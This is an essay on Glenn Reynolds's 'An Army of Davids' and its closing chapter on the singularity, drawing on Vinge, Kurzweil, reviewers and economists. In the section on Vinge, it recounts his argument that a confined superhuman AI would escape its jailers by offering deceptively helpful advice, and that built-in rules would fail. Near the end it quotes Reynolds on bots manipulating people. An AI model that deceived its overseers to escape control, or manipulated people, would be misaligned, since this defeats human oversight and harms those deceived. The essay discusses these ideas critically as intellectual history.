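# Glenn Reynolds on the approaching singularity in An Army of Davids

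## What does An Army of Davids argue, and where does the singularity come in?

Glenn Reynolds's *An Army of Davids* (2006) is a popular book about how technology shifts power from large organisations to individuals. His Davids are individuals and small groups, and his Goliaths are the organisations they now rival, such as newspapers, record labels, corporations and government agencies. Most of the book covers developments already visible in 2006, especially blogs. The twelfth and last numbered chapter, "The Approaching Singularity", is about a possible future event. A technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that forecasts made before it fail. In the accounts Reynolds drew on, the usual cause is superhuman intelligence, meaning a machine or enhanced human mind well beyond the ablest people in general ability. The chapter takes up about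 17 of the book's 289 pages, and its connection to the rest of the book may not be obvious.

### The author

Reynolds is a law professor at the University of Tennessee. He started his political blog, Instapundit, in August 2001 as a project for his internet law class, and by 2006 it drew 500,000 hits on a busy day, according to The Week's *An Army of Davids*, a round-up of the book's reviews.

Reynolds was interested in technology policy before he started the blog. He co-wrote a book on space law in 1989, and John Podhoretz's New York Post review, preserved by KSL as *'Army of Davids'*, mentions that Reynolds drafted a position paper on space for Al Gore's 1988 campaign. Cato Unbound's *Glenn Reynolds*, a biographical note from shortly before *An Army of Davids* came out, says he had also been executive chairman of the National Space Society and served on a White House advisory panel on space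 policy. In November 2002 he published a study of how to regulate nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He recommended modest government rules and open professional conduct so that the public would trust the field, as UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002) reported. He covered the same subject at length in a law journal article, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), where the first option he considers is "relinquishment", or deliberately giving up research on a dangerous technology.

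By the time of the 2002 study, Reynolds also sat on the board of directors of the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, which K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded in 1986. The Foresight Institute (2003) described its purpose as preparing society for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of using tiny machines to build objects molecule by molecule. Its advisers then included Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Reynolds later left the directorship and became an adviser too; SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute* lists him beside Kurzweil in July 2013. So the later chapters of *An Army of Davids*, which surprised people who knew Reynolds for his politics, came out of years of work among people who took it for granted that molecular manufacturing and thinking machines were things to plan for.

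### Why size paid, and why it might stop paying

According to Kevin Holtsberry's summary in Collected Miscellany, *An Army of Davids by Glenn Reynolds* (2006), the argument starts with societies before the industrial revolution, which centred on the small and the local. Industrialisation then favoured large organisations. Economies of scale meant that each item cost less to make as a producer made more of them, the division of labour rewarded producers who could bring many specialists together, and ordinary people could not afford the machines. Reynolds regards the two or three centuries in which large organisations dominated as an unusual period that is now ending.

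A fall in the minimum efficient scale of production closes the gap. In economics, this scale is the smallest output at which a producer's cost per unit is about as low as it can get. A producer who must spend a large sum before making the first copy has to sell many copies to spread that cost. If the sum shrinks, small producers are at less of a disadvantage.

An Army of Davids gives the example of J. D. Johannes, a blogger who set out to follow a platoon of Marines in Iraq and make a documentary about them. Holtsberry reports that such a film would once have cost close to $100,000, but by 2006 a person could make one for about $7,000. At the old price, Johannes would have had to persuade a television station or a film studio to back him. If 5,000 people paid to watch the film, covering its budget would now take $1.40 from each of them instead of $20.

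Large organisations not only provide equipment but also get people to work together. On this second point, Reynolds relies on the idea that organisations are changing mainly because communication has become so cheap. *Reading :: An Army of Davids* (2006), a review on an academic's blog, traces this idea to the management scholar Thomas W. Malone. Podhoretz picks out the book's best illustration. If someone had called a conference in the mid-1990s to plan how to put the world's information online, the delegates would have despaired at the amount of it. Instead, millions of people put up whatever interested them without any such plan, mostly for no pay, and Reynolds could write in a bar with "most of human knowledge at my fingertips". He calls this horizontal knowledge because it passes between equals instead of coming down from an authority.

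Reynolds also thinks that a person can now earn a reputation without an institution. Readers who cannot check a report have to trust the newspaper's name. In *The Rise of Guerrilla Media* (2006), an extract from the book that the journal The New Atlantis printed before publication, he grants that a newspaper with a reputation to protect can slant its reporting only so far. But on Amazon, or on the technology site Slashdot, anyone can look up what a stranger has said before and what others thought of it, which is more than most newspapers of the time offered about their own reporters.

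### Beer, music and blogs

Reynolds bases much of this argument on his own hobbies. He brewed beer at home because he found commercial beer inoffensive but unsatisfying. In his account, home brewers gave drinkers something to compare with commercial beer, and the competition led the big breweries to make better beer without putting them out of business.

Music is a clearer example of the fall in cost. According to Podhoretz, Reynolds could take an album from first recording to final mix in his own basement, using Polish software on a computer that cost $1,500. The same work had once required a studio worth millions. He and his brother also put African music online. A popular Ugandan rock band mailed him a few CDs, he remixed them, and the band began to earn a few hundred dollars a month in royalties, which is a good deal of money in Uganda, though not for an American group.

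Blogging is the example Reynolds cares about most. The extract opens with Zeyad, a 28-year-old dental student in Baghdad who had never worked as a journalist. An American blogger sent him a digital camera by courier, and the shipping cost more than the camera. Zeyad was still learning to use it when more than 20,000 people marched against terrorism and the Baath party. The Western press largely ignored the march, but hundreds of thousands of people saw his pictures, and within a week a national magazine had reprinted them. Reynolds returns to his beer comparison to explain why amateurs like Zeyad could compete with newspapers. The papers had cut foreign bureaus and staff in small steps, each hard to notice, until their product lost its flavour.

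It is harder to tell how far Reynolds thinks all this will go, because he tends to make a strong claim and then qualify it. In the extract he announces "the end of the power of Big Media" and compares it to the Reformation, then concedes that blogs won't end the traditional press, just as Martin Luther didn't end the papacy. The Week presented the strong version of the book's argument, writing that the days of big corporations and dictatorial states "are numbered". Reynolds's own description, in the P2P Foundation's *Army of Davids*, is much milder. He does not think the internet makes nation-states obsolete or impotent, because its users live in the real world, where governments can coerce them, and he cites the closing of the file-sharing service Napster as proof that coercion works. The book's conclusion fits this milder reading. In a line quoted in *Book review* (2006), he hopes for a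 balance that looks "a bit more like the eighteenth century than the twentieth". In this picture, large firms survive if they serve small ones, as eBay serves the people who make a living selling on it.

*Glenn Reynolds' Upside-Down Version of History* (2005), a blog post from nine months before the book, disputes Reynolds' account of history. It argues that in most industries economies of scale run out at a modest size, far below that of the average factory, and that bureaucracy and distribution costs then cancel the gains. The objection is serious because, if big firms never owed their size to efficient production, something else sustains them, and cheaper tools will not necessarily bring them down. Recording and publishing suit Reynolds' argument best, since the price of equipment plainly did keep people out of those trades, and steel and insurance would have been a harder test.

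### From present trends to the singularity

Joshua Sharf, in a review that the Conservative Book Club reposted, divides the book into a part on trends already under way and a part on technology just over the horizon. The second part begins about two-thirds of the way through, at chapter 9, which is about nanotechnology. Reynolds writes there that "the ultimate empowerer of ordinary people may well turn out to be nanotechnology", in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power* reproduces. He expects a change as big as the industrial revolution but in a different direction. His reasoning is that if a cheap machine could assemble goods from molecules, factories would lose their cost advantage, just as recording studios lost theirs to the basement studio.

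Chapter 10, on longer lives, fits less well. It contains a long interview with Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge researcher on ageing, who looks forward to the moment when medicine postpones ageing in middle-aged people faster than time passes. Reynolds argues that people with more healthy years will be more productive and creative, and so more powerful. In *Review of An Army of Davids by Glenn Reynolds*, Heleen (2006), then a master's student in new media, could not see why living longer should give anyone more power. As a general claim it does not follow, because if everybody gains thirty years, the heads of the Goliaths gain them too. *Book review* distinguishes the trends in the book that the army of Davids creates from those that merely benefit it, such as longer life.

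Chapter 11 turns to space, where Reynolds expects private companies to do what a cautious NASA cannot. He also spends several pages on Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. John Walker, in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2006), joked that this was a garage start-up he would love to work on. The joke is fair, because some of Reynolds's enthusiasms have little to do with small groups and cheap tools.

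The book then turns to the singularity, an idea that did not originate with Reynolds. The mathematician John von Neumann first used the word for the effects of technology, as Williams notes in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, and Kurzweil defines it as a period in which change is so rapid and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) describes the claim as being that computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology will together speed up until, almost at once, they alter what it means to be human.

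The singularity belongs in Reynolds's book because it is his thesis taken to its limit. In the earlier chapters he tracks how much a single person can do compared with what takes a large organisation. Cheap software raises that ratio in music, and a blog raises it in journalism. Molecular manufacturing would raise it for physical goods. If it kept rising in every field, eventually there would be nothing that only a large organisation could do, and individuals would hold "powers once thought available only to nation-states, superheroes or gods", as The Week quotes the book.

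The step to the singularity is bigger than it looks, though. A home-brewing kit changes the price of beer but not the brewer. The technology in chapter 12 changes the person, since Walker describes the chapter's subject as the merging of human and machine intelligence. The thesis needs this augmentation, the raising of human abilities by technology, because a separate machine mind of superhuman intelligence would not obviously be a tool individuals could use, and the economics of basement studios doesn't settle whom it would serve. The definition of a singularity raises a second problem. If it is the point past which forecasts fail, a forecast that it will favour the little guy needs more support than a trend extrapolated from blogging and home brewing.

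### How readers took it

Most reviewers liked the book but said little about its last third. Podhoretz promised that nobody would publish a more exciting or inspiring book that year. *Reading :: An Army of Davids* says the book simplifies a good deal and offers little new to anyone who follows the subject, but still prefers it to the other popular books on it. Heleen said she already knew 80 per cent of it and liked only the end, where Reynolds describes the Goliaths working with the Davids. Sharf thought the second half was more imaginative but more limited, and wished Reynolds had borrowed from the science fiction writers who had tried to work out how such technologies would change a society. Sharf's own list of what is coming includes nanotechnology, space travel and the remaking of planets, but not the singularity.

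Hostile reviews criticized Reynolds for neglecting the harm that empowered individuals might do. Publishers Weekly's *An Army of Davids* called him naive for this and noted how little he said about the ethics of "the everyman becoming a superman". Andrew Keen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and critic of digital culture, took the criticism further in the Washington Examiner's *Army of One*. Reynolds admits that readers' views of these changes will depend on whether they think people are more often good than bad. Keen objects that Reynolds then moves on without arguing that people are more often good, as his case requires. This omission matters little for his discussion of blogs, but it matters far more for a chapter in which anyone may come to have the powers of a state.

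Kurzweil was one of several people who praised the book before publication. His endorsement, reprinted by the bookseller ValoreBooks, says that a student in a dorm room now has the capabilities of what used to be a multi-million-dollar studio, and that ordinary people will soon have the tools of production as well as the tools of creativity. The endorsement counts for little as independent support because Kurzweil was one of Reynolds's main sources on the singularity and advised the institute of which Reynolds was a director. Reynolds had also recently interviewed him on Instapundit about *The Singularity Is Near*. The Foresight Institute's *Reynolds interviews Kurzweil* shared that interview with the institute's readers.

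## What did Reynolds take from Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil?

Reynolds's idea of the singularity comes mostly from two writers who meant rather different things by it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and he thought people might not survive it. Ray Kurzweil meant the steep part of a growth curve, and he expected people to keep up by merging with their machines. Reynolds took his explanation of what causes the singularity from Kurzweil, but his definition is in some ways closer to Vinge's.

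### Vinge's runaway

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways technology might produce a mind greater than ours. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together do the same. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected a superhuman mind within thirty years. He gave specific dates because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

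The feedback in his argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in the 1960s. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpasses every human at such work will design better machines than humans can, and those machines will design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added that each round should take less time than the last, and compared the change to the rise of human beings. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die, while people can test it in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals.

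This is also why Vinge thought prediction would fail. A forecaster can reason about what people will want and what they will manage to build, because the forecaster is a person too. Once minds that no human can model make the important decisions, "our models must be discarded". Vinge saw the effect first among science fiction writers, who had once set their unknowable futures millions of years ahead and now found them only decades away. In an exchange with commentators, he agreed that nothing in his version of the singularity has to become infinite, although the word suggests a quantity that does. He claimed that superhuman minds would produce kinds of progress harder to understand than any before.

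Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of experts thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If the gap was that large, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers wouldn't be able to automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would have very powerful computers, but no machine would ever become aware.

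In the paper's abstract, Vinge warned that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". Good had imagined a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, the co-founder of the Foresight Institute, had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the jailers would be more than a century for the prisoner, who would surely find some helpful-sounding advice that led to release. Vinge also thought that building rules into the machine would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted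 kind. He thought a legal ban would fail for the same reason. He considered human extinction a possible result, and perhaps not the worst one.

Vinge was more hopeful about augmentation, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. But in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version published in Whole Earth Review, he admitted that he had hoped to find a clearly safer path there and had not. Amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", he wrote, because millions of years of habit make people treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be gentler. This is probably the most awkward passage in Vinge for Reynolds's book about empowered individuals.

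### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's argument covers the whole history of technology, with superhuman machines appearing near the end. His law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress is exponential. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) attributes this to positive feedback. Each stage uses the more capable methods produced by the last, so it goes faster. For instance, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones.

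People tend to notice exponential growth late. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, tells of a man whose lake has lily pads that double in number every few days. When they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. After seven doublings there are 128 times as many, and he comes home to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

Kurzweil applies this to technology as a whole by claiming that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the first contributes 20 years, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000. The unit is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because nobody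 has a way to measure progress in years.

Computing offers firmer numbers. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006), a computing magazine, that information technology doubles its power every year and will multiply it by a billion in 25 years. These two figures do not quite match:

- Twenty-five yearly doublings give 2^25, or about 34 million.
- A billion takes about 30 doublings. Fitting 30 doublings into 25 years, or 300 months, means one about every 10 months.

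Kurzweil's questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near* give the version whose arithmetic works, with growth by a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty.

Kurzweil also says that growth is often "double" exponential, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, which could close the gap. If the doubling time fell gradually from 12 months to about eight and a half, 25 years would be enough for a billionfold increase. But the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. With one doubling every two years, a common figure for computer chips, the increase over 25 years would be less than 6,000-fold.

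Kurzweil accepts the usual objection that exponential growth always runs out, as it does for rabbits that eat all the foliage, but only for single techniques. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then the industry moved to transistors. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such technique in computing and expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow it. He thinks the overall trend is predictable even though single projects are not, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the path of any molecule.

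Kurzweil differs greatly from Vinge in how much he thinks we can know about the singularity in advance. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, but adds that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one. He predicts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

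The other difference is who ends up with the intelligence. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain to connect people to computers. He expects the biological part of a person's thinking to stay fixed while the machine part doubles every year and predominates by the 2030s. After the singularity, he writes, there will be no distinction "between human and machine". Vinge's question of how people could control a separate and superior species then hardly arises, because people have become part of it. Vinge also noticed the difference in pace. In his notes for a September 2005 conference, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he put Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and may have no exact beginning or end.

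### The interview and the newspaper review

Reynolds interviewed Kurzweil on Instapundit in September 2005. In the part that the blog Isegoria reprinted, Kurzweil explains that the merger of people with technology is a precursor to the singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow". This is the feedback loop Good described, except that Kurzweil expects enhanced humans to keep up with it.

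The excerpts the Foresight Institute chose are about computing and the brain. Kurzweil told Reynolds that scientists already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions and would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. By 2030, he said, $1,000 would buy about a thousand times the computing power of a human brain. He expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth in 2020, and doubling that every year for ten years multiplies it by 1,024, which gives his figure. Several of his answers match his question-and-answer sheet for the book almost word for word. So the interview shows what Reynolds passed on to his readers, but it is weak evidence that Kurzweil's case had held up under hard questioning.

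Reynolds gave his own account a few weeks later in *Here It Comes* (2005), his Wall Street Journal review of Kurzweil's book. He defined the singularity as the time when technology has transformed society so much that predictions made today will probably be "very, very wide of the mark", and reported that it might be only three or four decades away. The future he drew from Kurzweil included people living to 300, a head-sized device with more computing power than all human brains together, and nanotechnology assemblers that could make almost anything out of sunlight and dirt. Ordinary people would be rich enough for things like space travel. He also repeated Kurzweil's warnings about engineered germs, nanobots and hostile AI.

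Reynolds's definition of the singularity does not mention intelligence. More powerful computers are one of several forecasts in the review, and the driving force is exponential progress, which Reynolds says moves "farther and faster than the mind can easily grasp". A forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, sorts believers into three camps. Reynolds belongs with Kurzweil in the "accelerating change" camp, though the fit is imperfect. The strong form of that camp's view is that people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, whereas Reynolds, like Vinge, defines the singularity by the failure of predictions.

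Vinge would have thought this definition left out the main thing, superhumanity. He called it "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Much of what Reynolds lists, including long lives and cheap goods, could be part of that glut.

Reviews of *An Army of Davids* suggest that its twelfth chapter also leans towards Kurzweil. Fourmilab's review places the chapter's remarks on increasing intelligence in the context of human and machine intelligence merging, which is Kurzweil's central forecast. John Podhoretz, in The Week's round-up of reviews, says Reynolds expects nanotechnology and AI to make the average person "better and stronger and smarter" within 30 years, which is augmentation on roughly Kurzweil's schedule. Neither review mentions Vinge or a separate machine mind that ends the human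 era. Vinge's influence shows in the idea that foresight has a limit, and much less in the fear that accompanied it.

### Two economists object

In a review of Kurzweil's book signed "John Q", the Australian economist John Quiggin doubted that progress was accelerating in general. His copy had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, though he could have downloaded shelves of other books in minutes. He thought this contrast was typical, because computing and communications had advanced rapidly while technical change almost everywhere else had "slowed to a crawl". He said that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, that biotechnology had recently produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the Pill, and that products of molecular nanotechnology were nowhere to be seen.

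Quiggin took only the trend in computing seriously, and he asked how it would affect the rest of the economy. He thought this depended on how demand responds as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, they spend more on computing in total, and a growing share of the economy advances as fast as computer chips do. If they buy less than twice as much, that share shrinks, and computing ends up almost free in an economy that otherwise carries on as before. Quiggin thought demand had so far been slightly above the level needed for computing's share to grow. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, though he would not rule out a burst of very fast growth.

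Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil in the comments. He said that computing had grown exponentially for a hundred years through five different kinds of hardware, and that physicists had calculated limits far beyond anything yet built. Another commenter answered that many things go on for a hundred years and then stop. Emerson was arguing that computing will keep improving, which Quiggin had mostly granted. Kurzweil addresses Quiggin's objection more directly. He expects everything important to become information technology, which he thinks will speed up progress in medicine and manufacturing. But that depends on nanotechnology, where Quiggin could find no progress.

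Arnold Kling, also an economist, worried that a machine with the raw capacity of a brain would do nothing useful until somebody worked out what software it should run. Vinge had conceded in 1993 that developing the software would probably involve many false starts. Kling wrote on Econlib (2005) that in the Reynolds interview Kurzweil "generically answers my objection". In the answer Kling quoted, Kurzweil said that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain. He said the resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, and a finished model would give programmers new techniques for building AI. A reader called Chris thought that Kling's objection still stood, because nobody was near understanding how the conscious mind works. The reader had a point, since researchers could map the brain's wiring in more detail without understanding what it does.

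Kling did not dismiss Kurzweil, however, and proposed a test the following month. He reasoned that if the pace of innovation doubled every decade, productivity growth might double too, from 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 per cent in the next and 14 per cent in the one after. Those rates would multiply productivity about sevenfold in twenty years. On Econlib (2005) he set a slightly lower threshold, writing that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, worries about debt and pensions would look trivial. Barkley Rosser replied in the comments that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades with little effect on productivity, as one would expect if each new round of research yielded less than the last.

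### Reynolds marks the forecasts in 2026

In February 2026 Reynolds quoted his old review and assessed its forecasts in an essay, part of which appeared on Hot Air as *Is The Singularity Here?*. He wrote that AI had advanced "farther than anyone, except possibly Kurzweil, expected" and that space travel was moving "by leaps and bounds". The promises of nanotechnology were coming true much more slowly than he had hoped, and longer lives were not "in evidence", although Kurzweil believed that average lifespans would soon rise by more than a year every year.

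This tally is fair, and on nanotechnology it is a considerable retreat. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued in Scientific American in September 2001 that robots could not assemble objects molecule by molecule. In his 2005 review, Reynolds wrote that Kurzweil, in answering Smalley, was fighting a battle "already won". Kurzweil expected table-top machines in the 2020s that could make just about anything. Their absence does not prove Smalley right, but the dispute was clearly not settled. The delay also matters more to Reynolds than to most people, because nanotechnology was his leading candidate for empowering ordinary people. Kurzweil's dates for medicine have also proved too early. He had said that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, by which time doctors could overcome most major diseases and slow ageing dramatically.

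Reynolds is too generous to himself in saying that hardly anyone expected so much from AI. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence runs to 2030. AI developers have answered Kling's question about software by a route that Kurzweil's reply did not depend on. The mid-2020s passed without an effective model of the whole brain, but developers got their results by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without first having to understand the brain. Reynolds's closing point does not require superhuman minds. In a passage previewing his next book, *Seductive AI*, and quoted by a hostile blog post, *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed* (2026), he says that bots need not be brilliant to manipulate people, who "aren't all that hard to fool".

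Apart from space travel, the results look much more like Quiggin's uneven world than a general acceleration. Kling's test supports the same conclusion, since output per person in 2025 was nowhere near five times its 2005 level. Whatever had sped up by then had not yet sped up the rest of the economy.

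## What did Reynolds expect the singularity to do for individuals and institutions?

Reynolds expected the singularity to make individuals far more powerful and large organisations less necessary. In the full passage, which Andrew Keen quotes in the Washington Examiner, he predicts that individuals will soon have the powers of "nation-states, superheroes or gods", based on the current rate of progress in biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and other fields. He does not treat AI as the cause of progress in the other fields.

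Reynolds's forecast combines two kinds of power. Launching a rocket or surviving a fatal disease takes power over nature, which everyone can gain at once. Collecting taxes and winning wars take power over other people, which is relative. Someone who could do in 2036 everything a government could do in 2006 would still be much weaker than the government of 2036.

### Getting used to it

Reynolds's examples in chapter 12 are mostly about the body. He expects people to regrow lost limbs and breathe under water, and he compares these abilities to changes doctors were already making with pacemakers and steroid treatments. He thinks people will get used to the new powers much as drivers of fast cars get used to how the road looks at speed.

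The medical comparison suits the examples he chose. A pacemaker steadies the heartbeat, and most patients stop noticing it. A regrown leg would be less strange than a pacemaker, since the patient had a leg before. Breathing under water would add an ability rather than restore one, but the swimmer would still be a person with ordinary wishes. In each case the technology changes what people can do, and they still decide whether to do it.

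The comparison with driving is weaker. Drivers get used to seventy miles an hour because their sense of what is normal shifts, but they can still steer and brake, and engineers build fast roads with gentle curves and large signs to suit human reactions. Feeling comfortable also doesn't make drivers safe, since those coming off a motorway tend to underestimate how fast they are still going. So the comparison supports a claim about feelings, that people will stop finding the new powers strange, which is probably right.

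It does not show that people could adapt to minds they cannot understand, which was Vinge's subject. John Walker, in his review of *The Singularity Is Near* for Fourmilab, thought the gap implied by Kurzweil's forecasts was probably "greater than between arthropod and anthropoid", or roughly between an insect and an ape. Cockroaches adapt to human kitchens without understanding what kitchens are for, but this does not empower them in the way Reynolds expects the singularity to empower people.

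Reynolds could reply that people will improve too. If augmentation raises human abilities in small steps, enhanced people may always be able to follow minds slightly ahead of their own. This would require augmentation to keep pace with the machines and reach most people. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* thought that "most of humanity won't take part", and pictured a small group moving out of sight of everyone else while still having to protect its supplies from the envy and outrage of those left behind. In that case, augmentation would create a new powerful elite.

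### What nanotechnology would take from the Goliaths

Molecular nanotechnology would take individuals from the basement studio to these larger powers. The owner of a desktop machine that assembled goods from molecules would pay for raw materials, energy and a design, and the design would be a file that cost almost nothing to copy. If the machine could also build copies of itself, as Eric Drexler had proposed, it would be cheap too. For a great many products, making a single item would then cost no more per item than making many.

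Reynolds expected the effects to extend beyond consumer goods. In the extracts from chapter 9 that the Foresight Institute published, he says governments will no longer be the only worry, because small groups will have powers that only states had before. He expected people to use these powers "sometimes for good, and sometimes for ill".

Reynolds expected that large organisations would mainly lose their hold over people who have no other way to earn a living or get things made. He writes that individuals now "control the means of production", and he enjoyed using Marx's language to make a case for capitalism. In January 2006, according to Cato Unbound's *Capitalism and More* (2006), he argued that technology and markets could help individuals and small groups to "achieve the worker's paradise". He thought small privately owned zones within the open internet might be especially good places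 for this.

Companies and political parties survive in Reynolds's account, but they have to attract people instead of commanding them. In another passage that Keen quotes, Reynolds says success will come from making use of "lots of people doing what they want to do", whereas earlier organisers tried to make people do what the organisers wanted. Joshua Sharf, in a review that the Conservative Book Club reposted, describes the new rivals of the old institutions as "huge decentralized institutions". This is an important qualification, because a David who sells from home on eBay still pays the fees that eBay sets.

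### "A pack, not a herd"

If individuals gain the powers of states, some will use those powers to kill people. Reynolds answers that other citizens will stop them. He calls such citizens "a pack, not a herd", which is also the title of chapter 5, because they act together on their own initiative instead of waiting for a leader.

His main example is United Airlines Flight 93 on 11 September 2001. Norman Vasu and Tom Quiggin, security researchers in Singapore, give a timeline in RSIS's *People Power in the War on Terrorism* (2006). The first hijacking began at 8:14. Passengers on Flight 93 learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and worked out that their own hijackers did not intend to land and negotiate. They made a plan and attacked at about 9:57. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:02, 108 minutes after the first hijacking began. Reynolds, who puts the interval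 at 109 minutes, concludes that the terrorists had an advantage over bureaucracies but not over civilians.

His other example from that day is the evacuation of lower Manhattan by boat, which he says the operators of ferries, commercial boats and pleasure craft ran themselves for four days before federal authorities took over. The reviewer in Government Executive's *Beating Up Government* (2006) looked up the magazine article that Reynolds cites and found a different account, in which the Coast Guard was already in crisis mode when the second plane hit and had a floating command centre working by 10:45 that morning. The reviewer also notes that Reynolds himself describes several government schemes for recruiting citizens, including a Coast Guard programme for boaters and NASA's use of amateur astronomers to watch for asteroids.

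PJ Media's *A Pack, Not a Herd*, a post on Reynolds's blog, also fits this mixed picture. It quotes a Jonathan Rauch column about local volunteer networks, such as a reserve corps of retired doctors and nurses, which Rauch presents as a response to a call from the president. Most of Reynolds's evidence is about citizens and officials working together, and it gives little support to his complaint that officials see the public as sheep.

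Flight 93 is better evidence, but for a narrower claim. The passengers had time to find out what was happening, and the hijackers were few and within reach. On the three earlier planes, people did not know what they were facing, and the hijackers succeeded. Everyone aboard Flight 93 still died. People facing an engineered germ might have none of the passengers' advantages, because it could spread widely before anyone knew an attack had begun.

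*Technological Messianism*, a Catholic Exchange essay on the book, points out that the hijackers were Davids too. Technology had let a handful of men strike America in a way that Hitler, Tojo and Mussolini could not with three states behind them. The essay adds that nearly every terrorist thinks of himself as David. As such attacks get easier, a frightened Goliath may turn into Leviathan, a state that gives up its citizens' rights for safety, and individuals would then lose through politics what they had gained from cheap tools.

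Reynolds gives a partial answer in his chapter on nanotechnology, where he argues that a world in which everyone has the technology is probably less threatening than one in which a government monopolises it. Such a world would be rich, which "doesn't preclude bad behavior, but it helps", and no single group could easily dominate the others. This is persuasive about governments but less so about small groups, because a large majority of decent people is little protection if attacking is much easier than defending.

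### Who would be left behind?

John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, agrees with Reynolds about misuse. In his Fourmilab review of *An Army of Davids*, he calls empowerment morally neutral because it lets good people do more good and bad people do more harm. But he thinks most people, by a large margin, are good, and that with the right tools they could act as a "societal immune system" against the bad ones. He expects this to work far better than repression from above or giving up technology out of fear. The comparison is apt, though immune systems generally respond after an infection has started, and they sometimes fail.

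Walker also liked the economics. He read the chapters on work as a guide to how jobs would move from office towers to people's homes. He thought the chapters probably contained a dozen ideas for companies that could grow as big as eBay or Amazon.

Walker worries about people who would not do well on their own. He writes that a world of entrepreneurs suits the intelligent and self-motivated, but for everyone well above average in intelligence, someone else is equally far below. Employers have already got rid of whole categories of jobs for people of average or lower ability. The eighteenth century, which Reynolds wants the future to resemble, had plenty of useful work for such people, and Walker asks what they will do in the twenty-first.

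He thought training made the problem worse, because government schools had long turned out "worker-bees" with little initiative. At the time he was writing, French students were rioting against a plan to weaken job security in a first job. He suspected that Reynolds was optimistic partly because Reynolds spent his days with ambitious law students.

Walker still expected more freedom and wealth to make the future better than the past. He suggested research into raising everyone's intelligence, an idea he took from Timothy Leary. The timing is a problem, because tools that replace office workers may well arrive long before any treatment that makes people more intelligent. Raising everyone's ability would also leave their ranking unchanged. That would help if earning a good living requires a certain level of ability, but much less if it requires people to be more able than their competitors.

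Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, criticised this way of thinking on political grounds in Amor Mundi's *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007). He mentions Reynolds only once, as an example of "technophilic neoconservatism". His main target is the small groups who look forward to superintelligence, very long lives and limitless goods, because he thinks they show the habits of more mainstream writers like Reynolds in a pure form. Carrico says these groups prefer technical fixes to dealing with social problems, and rule by experts to democratic debate, and that they present their favoured future as inevitable, which suits people who already hold power.

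Such predictions have a long history. Carrico quotes Henry Ford, who wrote in 1929 that aeroplanes, radio and film would soon bring the world to complete understanding and eventually to a "United States of the World". In 1944, during the Second World War, George Orwell complained that people were still saying the aeroplane and the radio had abolished distance.

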